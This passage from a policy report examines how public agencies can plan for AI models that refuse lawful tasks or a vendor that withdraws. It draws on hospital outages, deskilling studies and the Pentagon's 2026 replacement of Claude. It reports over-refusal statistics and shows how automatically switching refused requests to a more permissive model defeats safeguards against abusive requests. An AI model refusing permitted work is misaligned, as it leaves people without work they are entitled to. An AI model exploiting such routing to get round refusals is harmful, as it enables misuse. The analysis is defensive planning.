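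Overall totals can hide the damage an outage does at individual sites. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found that daily admissions at infected English hospitals fell by about 6% during the 2017 attack, but total activity across all hospital trusts did not change significantly. Some of the burden may move to nearby sites. During a month-long attack on four US hospitals in 2021, two nearby emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). An agency that expects help from its neighbours should check that they don't rely on the same AI vendor.

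*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) concluded that patients who need treatment within minutes or hours, such as those with stroke, cardiac arrest or major injuries, are especially vulnerable. So are patients whose treatment depends on digital equipment and whose condition can worsen quickly, including some with cancer or diabetes. The study collected 132 kinds of harm from 59 studies and another 184 from Reddit posts. These counts do not show how often harm occurs, and records of harm may be incomplete because an attack can also disable the incident-reporting system.

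Some tasks have no manual version. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes a radiotherapy department that resumed treating 20 patients after restoring a server on the second day. Fewer than ten others waited two weeks to start treatment while staff rebuilt the software that plans radiation doses. For work like this, a planner needs a second system rather than staff working on paper.

Ransomware usually does much more damage than an AI refusal because it can cut off patient records, telephones and laboratory results, whereas a refusal normally leaves an agency's databases and telephones working. The rise in deaths is therefore a poor estimate of what a refusal would do. The hospital evidence is more useful for showing how the harm spreads. A complete withdrawal of AI could be more like a ransomware attack if staff had no other way to reach their data.

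### Emergency call centres in July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed computers around the world. Emergency call centres in several US states could still receive calls but lost the software that records them and helps dispatch crews. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reported that staff in Phoenix wrote down callers' details by hand. Just after midnight, the centre in Gloucester County, New Jersey, lost its dispatch software and the system that alerts fire and ambulance crews. It called in off-duty dispatchers, who helped take calls and keep records with pen and paper, according to The Sun Papers' *How worldwide CrowdStrike outage affected the county*.

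Portland's mayor declared an emergency at 3 a.m. Staff briefly took calls manually, and the dispatch system was working again by 6 a.m. The City of Portland announced that the outage had "No Impacts to 911". Callers may have been able to get through, but crews could still have arrived later than usual. Such delays are hard to measure from handwritten logs unless staff write down the time at each step.

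These centres coped partly because the software supported a job that people were still doing. Call-takers question callers and judge urgency on every shift, with or without a dispatch screen, and Gloucester County had trained colleagues it could call in. An agency whose model does the judging is less able to cope without it. Its staff may be able to return to an old tool, as Pentagon staff did with spreadsheets in 2026, but they also need to remember how to do the analysis to use the tool well.

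### Whether skills fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to take over when the machine fails, which is often when the work is hardest. But skills decline without use, and operators get less practice as the automation becomes more reliable. Bainbridge also pointed out that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run the process by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

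The best-known evidence of such a decline after AI use comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

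Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The finding has several weaknesses. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) notes that the study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed between the two periods.

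Another result points to a cause other than lost skill. With the AI tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. If the tool helped at all, something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered detection in both groups. Budzyń and colleagues suggested instead that doctors who rely on the tool become less attentive without it. In a later reply to critics, they called their work "hypothesis-generating".

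A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used an AI tool. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the tool. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

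| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The less experienced doctors did better with the tool, but neither group's results after using it differed significantly from its results before, once adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

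Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that any decline may disappear once the tool is gone. If so, staff would recover their skills during a long withdrawal, but on its first day they would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

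The evidence is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from summarising field reports or planning evacuation routes. But the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Staff who leave almost every task to a model get far less practice, so planners should not assume their skills will last.

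Staff don't need to keep every skill that AI replaces. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts of the job, and that this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommended scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. A public agency should start this practice with the tasks that can least tolerate delay. New employees should learn those tasks by hand before they use the model, since they have no earlier skill to recover.

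### What the continuity directives require

US federal agencies already have to train staff and test their continuity plans, so they can add the loss of AI to existing exercises. The table lists some of the duties in FEMA's 2024 directive on managing continuity programmes, with a suggested addition for each.

| Existing duty | How often | What to add for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test contact lists for key staff and partners | Monthly | The people who can do each task by hand |
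| Test primary and contingency communications and IT systems | Quarterly | Log-ins and search tools that work without the model |
| Train continuity staff in their own tasks | Yearly | Practice with the model off |
| Train officials who hold delegated authority | Yearly | When to extend deadlines and start triage |
| Exercise each Primary Mission Essential Function | Yearly | A shift without the AI vendor |
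| Exercise every other Mission Essential Function | Every two years | The same, or a shorter version |

An agency could meet these requirements without switching off a model. The exercises have to show that a function can continue under one of the options in the agency's plan, such as moving staff to another site. If the same AI service works at the other site, the agency passes without learning how much it depends on that service. FEMA also requires agencies to base their evaluations on the threats in their own risk assessments, so an agency that lists refusals and vendor withdrawal as threats should include them in its exercises.

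The directive also requires tests to resemble the everyday working environment, which favours real tasks over a discussion around a table. After each exercise, the responsible officials must approve a report and the agency must track the corrections. Plans must cover at least 30 days of disruption, long enough for the backlog in the staffing example to become a serious problem.

### Injecting refusals without warning

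The cheapest exercise tests whether staff notice a refusal. The agency's software holds back the model's answer to an ordinary task and shows the user a refusal, a deflection or a blank output instead. An exercise controller keeps the real answer and releases it if the task reaches, say, half its maximum tolerable delay. For tasks that can wait only a few minutes, testers should use invented requests, because there isn't time to hold back a real answer safely. The controller must stop the exercise during a real emergency.

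Staff should know that injections happen during the year, but not when. Managers should promise not to punish anyone who misses one, or people will warn each other and the results will become worthless. Most of the injections should be deflections, the hardest kind to spot. Even if staff catch all 60 injected deflections, by the rule of three they could still be missing up to about 5% of deflections.

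The exercise should continue after someone raises the alarm, until a person has finished the task. An officer may notice the refusal within a minute but then spend an hour looking for a colleague with access to the records.

### Withdrawing the vendor for a shift

A withdrawal exercise cuts off every product that uses the vendor's models, including those inside contractors' platforms, for a full shift. An hour is too short because staff may spend it finishing work the model has already started, and the exercise would miss the extra mistakes tired people make towards the end of a shift. A team can begin with copies of old tasks and move to live work on a quiet day, with a controller ready to restore the service. Supervisors should actually triage requests and tell some users that theirs will wait.

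Both exercises should record the same four measures.

| Measure | How to record it | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the failed output to the first report of it | Improve alarms and train staff to spot deflections |
| Time to resume | From that report to the start of work by hand | Fix call-out lists, log-ins and procedures |
| Output | Usable results per person per shift | Recalculate the number of staff |
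| Errors | Mistakes that a second person finds in a sample | Decide which checks staff must never skip |

The withdrawal exercise replaces the guess of 40 minutes per task with a measurement. Suppose that 20 people complete only 150 tasks in an eight-hour shift instead of the expected 240. Each task then takes 64 minutes on average, so replacing the model completely would take 160 people, not 100. If a little practice and better instructions help them complete 200 tasks in the next exercise, the average falls to 48 minutes and the requirement to 120 people.

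To compare error rates, the checker should review a mix of results from people and the model without knowing which is which. People working by hand may be slower but more accurate, so the check can also reveal weaknesses in the model. Small samples give only a rough estimate. If 5 of 50 results contain mistakes, the estimated error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

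Nobody seems to have established how often office staff must practise to keep skills like these. An agency can start with two withdrawal exercises a year for its most urgent functions and compare the results. If the time per task or the number of errors rises from one exercise to the next, staff need more practice in between.

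## How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude in 2026

The Pentagon took 220 days to stop using Claude, counting from the order on 27 February 2026 to the statement on 5 October that use had ended. That is more than seven times the 30 days of disruption that federal continuity plans must cover. Changing the model itself takes minutes, but certifying a substitute, rebuilding the software around it and persuading people to switch took far longer.

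### The dispute and the fear of relying on one model

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and asked for "all lawful uses" that September, according to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its two limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the company from the department's supply chain on 3 March 2026. Two courts later disagreed with each other about that decision.

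Emil Michael began to fear that a model might refuse in the middle of an operation after Anthropic asked Palantir, which runs the Maven data platform, whether the military had used Claude in the January raid in Venezuela. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Michael then warned Hegseth how much the department depended on a supplier with no alternative. Michael also worried that a rogue developer might sabotage the model or train it to ignore instructions.

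In September, Michael gave another reason, which would apply even to a model that never refused. He said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model from any company, because that model might fall behind its competitors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He had earlier acknowledged that Anthropic became so deeply embedded partly because its rivals did less to place their own engineers with customers.

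### From the order to the announcement

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | President Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; the Pentagon gets six months |
| 28 February | 1 | The US and Israel attack Iran; the US military keeps using Claude |
| 8 June | 101 | The Pentagon is reportedly still testing replacements for classified systems |
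| 27 August | 181 | The six months run out |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says that about 90% has moved |
| 30 September | 215 | A later deadline passes |
| 5 October | 220 | The Pentagon says that it has ceased using Anthropic's products |
| 20 November | 266 | Michael says that the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities" |

The war made Claude hard to give up. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then passed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Staff also used the technology to help write one-page briefs for their superiors.

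Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours with AI, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Working eight hours a day for ten days, those 50 people would have spent 4,000 hours. Sankar sells the software and was talking about AI in general, so his comparison probably overstates the saving. But even if he exaggerated tenfold, few headquarters could find enough planners to go back to the old method during a war.

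An official told Reuters, in a report published by Military Times, that staff were using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets manually, a job Claude had done before.

The Pentagon seems to have missed its deadline, though sources differ on what the deadline was. The BBC counted six months from 27 February, which would make the department 39 days late. The BBC could not establish why. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a law-firm note, gives the deadline as 30 September. That fits Michael's remark on 10 September that the work would be finished by the end of the month.

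Michael's figure of 90% is hard to interpret because he did not say how he had measured it. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) described it as the share of the classified AI workload, which might mean systems, users or requests. At an even pace, a move that was 90% complete after 195 days would finish on about day 217. The October announcement is therefore plausible, but large software projects rarely go at an even pace, and the hardest systems often move last.

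### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Maven matters most to the estimate of switching time because the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, as Mathews (2026) reported in March. On 10 September, Michael said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". In early October, the BBC's sources, who included former defence officials and contractors, said the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They also said Claude was embedded in Maven.

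Other reports narrow down when Maven could have moved off Claude. On 12 March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that its products were integrated with Anthropic's and would "probably" work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). On 8 June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven had moved by about 10 July, 133 days after the order. If Claude was still working inside Maven in late September, the move took at least seven months.

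Both accounts could be partly true. Sankar said that people who build AI applications choose which models to use, so Palantir might have moved its own standard functions early while some users kept Claude in workflows they had built themselves. The BBC's sources may also have been describing use elsewhere in the department, or repeating old information. Michael and Palantir had reason to make the change look easy. A planner who wants a single estimate for a deeply embedded platform should use the longer one, since underestimating the time is more dangerous than overestimating it.

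### Developments after the announcement

The Pentagon told MeriTalk, as it had told the BBC, that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Sankar told CBS on 11 October that the department had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations. Eight days later, Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael had ruled out a return.

Michael's next comments, on 20 November, were less categorical. When a CNBC interviewer asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for war activities, for supply-chain activities or for "those things that they refuse to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He did not rule out other uses.

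Cybersecurity may be an exception. In May, Michael had called Anthropic's Mythos model, which is particularly good at finding and fixing software weaknesses, a separate national security matter that the whole government was handling. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff had used Mythos throughout the dispute. The 220 days may therefore measure only how long the department took to stop its main uses of Claude.

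### What took the time

Nobody has published a breakdown of how many days each step took, but officials and contractors have described what the steps were.

A new system needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor expected that recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products would take months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on a classified network takes months.

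The whole move took a little over seven months, well short of Saunders's estimate. One likely reason is that his estimate was for replacing an entire system, whereas the Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it. Another is that the department gave the work high priority, and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's formal exclusion. An ordinary agency would have less influence over its security reviewers and suppliers, so it should not assume it could move as fast.

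Maven contained many prompts and workflows (automated series of tasks) that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers also stood to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data. A prompt that works well with one model may produce worse results, or a refusal, with another, so someone has to retest each prompt.

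Kahn described Claude as sitting on top of existing software, much like a chatbot, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. That probably made it easier to remove. An agency whose AI agents can close roads or allocate beds would also have to test every action a replacement agent can take.

The Pentagon ordered contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products and to start phasing them out, and it asked some to certify that they did not use them. Microsoft asked for a pause to avoid hampering soldiers, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). An agency that already knew which models its contractors' platforms used could skip much of this work.

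**Retraining.** People who have used a model for months know which of its answers to double-check. Kahn warned that after a switch, they may keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. She thought they would be slightly more likely to trust the new model too much at first. The switch would most affect the heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate workflows.

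Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still building workflows with it. Others prepared to go back to it, expecting the dispute to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between committing fully to a rival and removing Claude in a way that allowed a quick return. One official called the change wasteful but said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it.

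If the old service had suddenly stopped, reluctance to switch would matter much less, but certification and rebuilding would still take time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that certification takes five months, then rebuilding takes two and then retraining takes one. An agency that starts after losing its vendor needs eight months. It needs three if it has already certified a substitute, and one if it has also tested its prompts on that substitute. Early certification could therefore save the most time.

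### How users judged the replacements

Michael said the change had "been great". He said military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. An IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. They may have been describing different versions, since Michael spoke later, after the vendors had updated their models.

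Developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, which Pentagon staff had used widely to write software. A senior official agreed that the loss hurt but said developers should not depend on a single tool.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could equal four hours of work on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, on which staff could not build agents, connect their own software or use AI inside their email. The twelvefold difference is therefore weak evidence about the models themselves. An agency can lose much of an AI system's value if it installs an equally capable model without the connections that made the first one useful.

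These are all impressions, mostly from people who were anonymous or had a stake in the outcome. An agency that still has the old model can get better evidence by running the same past tasks through it and its replacement, then scoring the results blind.

### A planned withdrawal with the old system still running

The Pentagon's experience is evidence about leaving a vendor on a schedule, because Claude kept running for most of the seven months. Staff could finish urgent work on it while others prepared the substitutes. If it had stopped working on 27 February, the military would have entered the war with Iran a day later without its main tool for sorting intelligence. The department might have approved replacements faster, perhaps with weaker security checks, but staff would have had to work by hand in the meantime.

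The case is even less informative about a refusal during an operation, which Michael feared. Neither Reuters nor the BBC reported that Claude had refused a task in the war. A single refusal requires a fallback only for that task, though perhaps within minutes.

The two problems are connected because a second model can take over a refused task almost at once only if it is already approved. A model that still needs months of security review can't help in an emergency. The Pentagon had no approved second model at the time of the Venezuela raid, so staff would have had to reword a refused request or do the task themselves.

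## Buying from several AI vendors as a backup against refusal

A second vendor's model can take over a refused task only if it is ready before the refusal, and even then it may refuse the same request. If the software switches vendors after every refusal, an abusive request will also succeed whenever the most permissive model accepts it.

### Four contracts and one usable model

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Six months later, Claude was still the only model available in the military's classified systems, so the Pentagon had no backup for its classified work.

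Before an agency can use a second model as a backup, it needs to get security approval for the model, connect it to the agency's software, test it and give staff practice using it. These steps took the Pentagon more than seven months when it replaced Claude.

Security approval is often the slowest step in adding a vendor. According to Military Times, EdgeRunner AI said the military had told the company it could get clearance for secret data within three months, a process that normally takes 18 months or longer. The company attributed the speed partly to the urgency after Anthropic's exclusion.

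A backup model can't help if refused requests never reach it. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had named as Fable 5's fallback, refused none of the rare-disease requests when Okonkwo and colleagues sent them to it directly, but no system forwarded the requests that Fable 5 had refused. Even when a model answers, the answer may not be useful. The three models that answered put the correct diagnosis first in only 21–28% of cases.

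### Three levels of standby

| Level | What the agency pays for | Time to switch | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models running | Two sets of usage fees and a way to compare the answers | Seconds | Tasks that can wait only a few minutes |
| One model ready | Security approval, a minimum fee, tests after every update and a small share of live work | Minutes to hours | Most essential functions |
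| One model on paper | Legal and purchasing work | Months | Tasks that people can do by hand for a long time |

Of these arrangements, only running both models can reveal a deflection immediately, because the other model's full answer is available for comparison. But it also sends sensitive data to two companies.

A backup model stays ready only if people use it. An agency might send it 5% of routine tasks every day to find expired log-ins and broken prompts before an emergency. An open-weight model on the agency's own machines can serve as the backup, as it did for Hugging Face, and no vendor can switch it off. The agency then has to pay for the hardware and for people who can run it.

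No government seems to have published what a standby model costs, so these figures are invented. Suppose keeping a second vendor's model ready to use costs $240,000 a year more than only having a contract for it. If the first vendor withdraws, an agency with only the contract needs 200 days to bring the second model into use and spends $40,000 a day on extra staff during that time, or $8 million in total. Keeping the model ready saves money on average if the chance of a withdrawal is above 3% a year (240,000 ÷ 8,000,000). Any harm from delayed work would lower that threshold.

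### What governments have arranged

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its secret and more highly classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and Reflection, a startup. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the companies were still finalising contract details, and the department did not say when staff could use the models.

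Eight agreements do not provide eight independent models. Emil Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and a cloud provider may host another vendor's model. Several models can also depend on one platform. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, an opinion article, that Palantir owns the Maven platform, which gives users models from several companies. If Palantir withdrew the platform, Maven's users would lose all of those models at once. The original Maven project lost a supplier in 2018, when Google left after thousands of its employees protested.

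GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026 and that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off. For almost nine months, a user whose request Gemini declined had no other model on the platform to try.

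The clearest civilian example is USAi.gov, where the General Services Administration (GSA) offers federal agencies models from several vendors. After President Trump's order in February 2026, the GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from the platform and from its list of government-wide contracts, according to Harris and Cho. It restored Anthropic to both after a judge blocked the order on 26 March. A shared platform makes it easier to switch vendors, but its operator can also remove a vendor for every agency that uses it. No government outside the United States seems to have publicly described how it keeps a second language model ready in case the first refuses a task.

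### How often two models refuse the same request

Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first model refuses a lawful request and *p*₂ the probability that the second does. Score a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0. The covariance of the two scores is P(both) − *p*₁*p*₂, the amount by which joint refusals exceed what chance alone would produce. The standard deviation of each score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The correlation, *r*, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so

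P(both) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two vendors' models each refuse 5% of lawful requests. If their refusals are independent (correlation *r* = 0), both models refuse the same request 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 requests. If *r* = 0.5, both refuse about 2.6% of the time, or once in 38. The second vendor then removes about half of the refusals, while an agency that assumed independence might have expected it to remove 95%.

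Refusals can be this correlated even if the vendors have no hidden link. If 10% of an agency's requests concern weapons or pathogens, and each model independently refuses half of these and nothing else, each model's overall refusal rate is 5%. Both refuse 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5% of all requests, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.47. If an emergency makes every request sensitive, the share that both models refuse rises to 25%. Johns and colleagues warned that the few refusals in their test tended to be on high-consequence questions, including how troops must treat detainees.

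An agency that can send the same requests to both models can count joint refusals directly, task by task, instead of estimating *r*. If 300 random requests produce no joint refusals, the 95% upper bound on the joint refusal rate is about 1%, by the rule of three.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, which would run together and vote on each result. The expected gain depended on separately written programs failing on different inputs.

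Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether radar signals showed a threat that called for launching an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

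The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed on 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such cases, calculated from the test statistic in the paper. On two cases, eight programs failed.

The early analysis found that all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so copying within one university could not explain them. Four programmers, for example, had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Models from different vendors may likewise refuse the same tasks, since a lawful question about a nerve agent looks dangerous whichever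 company trained the model.

The programs were short, most of the people who wrote them had less than a year of outside programming experience, and the result concerns a single application. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of inaccuracy. The original paper claimed only that multiple versions might be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assumed independence, not that they were useless.

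### Errors and refusals that language models share

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models from different companies. An agency that buys the two best models may therefore get less variety than it expects.

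Models from different vendors can also be very similar. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

The study's hiring simulation resembles the problem of joint refusal more closely. Each of 20 imaginary firms used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the choices had been independent.

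These results concern wrong answers and rankings. Studies of refusals themselves give less consistent results:

- *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to produce misleading arguments. The refusal rates of Claude and GPT on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.68, but the correlation for every other pair was below 0.13 in size. The other two models hardly ever refused.
- Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, used harmless prompts written to provoke refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused.
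- *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) put 610 mental health conversations to 20 models. Claude Opus 5 refused ten and Claude Fable 5 refused three, with no overlap. No other model refused any.

The 0.68 in *DeflectBench* is probably too high to use as *r* in the formula, because refusal rates averaged over repeated attempts vary less by chance than single refusals do. With *r* at 0.68, two models that each refuse 5% of requests would both refuse the same request about 3.5% of the time. Some of the overlap in *FalseReject* would be expected by chance, since GPT-4.5 refused more than half of all the prompts. If it refused between 50% and 60% of them, *r* would be roughly 0.35 to 0.5.

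*HealthBench-Psych* shows that a second model from the same vendor can sometimes answer when the first makes an isolated refusal. Claude Opus 5 mostly refused questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from clinicians about patient care, while Claude Fable 5's three refusals all concerned diseases such as Alzheimer's. The study is too small to prove that the two models refuse independently, because unrelated refusals would have produced no overlap about 95% of the time.

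Choosing vendors from different countries may not help much. Weidener and colleagues found that a vendor's home region did not predict how often its models refused biology requests, and that the particular vendor mattered much more. However, they tested only one European model.

These studies suggest that models from two cautious vendors are likely to refuse many of the same requests, so the best backup for a cautious model is often a permissive one. A permissive backup solves the problem of lawful requests being refused but weakens the protection against abuse.

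### The most permissive vendor decides

The same arithmetic applies to requests that models ought to refuse. If two vendors' models each independently refuse 95% of abusive requests, and the software sends every refused request to the other model, both refuse about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). Adding a third model that refuses only 20% reduces the share that all the models refuse to about 18% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20), so about four out of five abusive requests succeed.

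Correlated refusals make a backup less valuable for lawful work, but here they give a little protection. If the strict models refuse everything that the permissive one refuses, the joint refusal rate rises from 18% to 20%, which is the permissive model's own rate. It can't go higher, because the request succeeds as soon as one model accepts it. Adding more strict vendors would not raise this limit.

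Weidener and colleagues' biology test shows how much the choice of backup matters. The table combines the test's refusal rates for Claude Opus 4.6 with those for two possible backups. Opus 4.6 refused all the requests in the right-hand column, so the combined rate there is the backup's own rate.

| Arrangement | Harmless requests still refused | Most dangerous requests still refused |
|---|---|---|
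| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 33.3% | 100% |
| With automatic switching to Grok 4.20 | At most 3.0% | 81.7% |
| With automatic switching to Mistral Large 3 | At most 0.4% | 0.9% |

Using Grok 4.20 as a backup would remove more than nine-tenths of the unnecessary refusals and keep most of the protection against harmful requests. Mistral Large 3 would remove slightly more unnecessary refusals but leave almost no protection. An agency should therefore choose a backup by how much more often it refuses harmful requests than legitimate ones, rather than by its overall refusal rate. A model that can distinguish toxins from ordinary proteins may still help an official track protesters, so the agency has to test for that separately.

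Michael has argued that one private company should not control the military's rules. With several vendors, no single company can block a lawful operation because of its own preferences. But if the system switches vendors automatically after a refusal, the least cautious company makes the decision, and no official has to take responsibility for overriding the refusal.

The public can't tell which of the Pentagon's vendors is the least cautious. The May 2026 agreements cover "lawful operational use", according to The Washington Times (2026). But the department has released no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse, as Senator Warren's office complained that July in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*.

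### When to switch automatically

A better arrangement is to switch to the backup automatically during outages and after known false alarms, and to have a person decide about every other refusal. The next table compares this with simpler rules. It assumes that the first model refuses 5% of lawful requests and 95% of abusive ones, and that a permissive backup refuses 1% and 20% respectively, independently of the first.

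| Rule after a refusal | Lawful requests stopped or waiting for a person | Abusive requests stopped or waiting for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 5% | 95% |
| Always switch | 0.05% | 19% |
| Switch for known false alarms; a person decides the rest | About 1% | About 93% |
| Run both models and stop if either refuses | About 6% | 96% |

The third row also assumes that 80% of refused lawful requests match the list of known false alarms, and that 2% of refused abusive requests do too. A person then has to review about 10 lawful requests in every 1,000 instead of 50. Abusive requests get only slightly more help than from the first model alone, provided that the reviewer rejects the abusive requests sent for review. If the list were loose enough to match half of the refused abusive requests, the share of abusive requests stopped or held would fall from 93% to 57%.

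The last row resembles two older systems that Knight and Leveson described. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they kept disagreeing. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Both systems were designed to stop on disagreement because the aircraft could land safely without the system and a train could wait. An agency can use the same rule for dangerous tasks with no urgent deadline, such as compiling a watch list.

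The software should recognise a task on the false-alarm list by its data source and template. If it relies on the user's description, anyone can get an abusive request through by calling it log analysis. Someone should also check a sample of the requests switched to another vendor.

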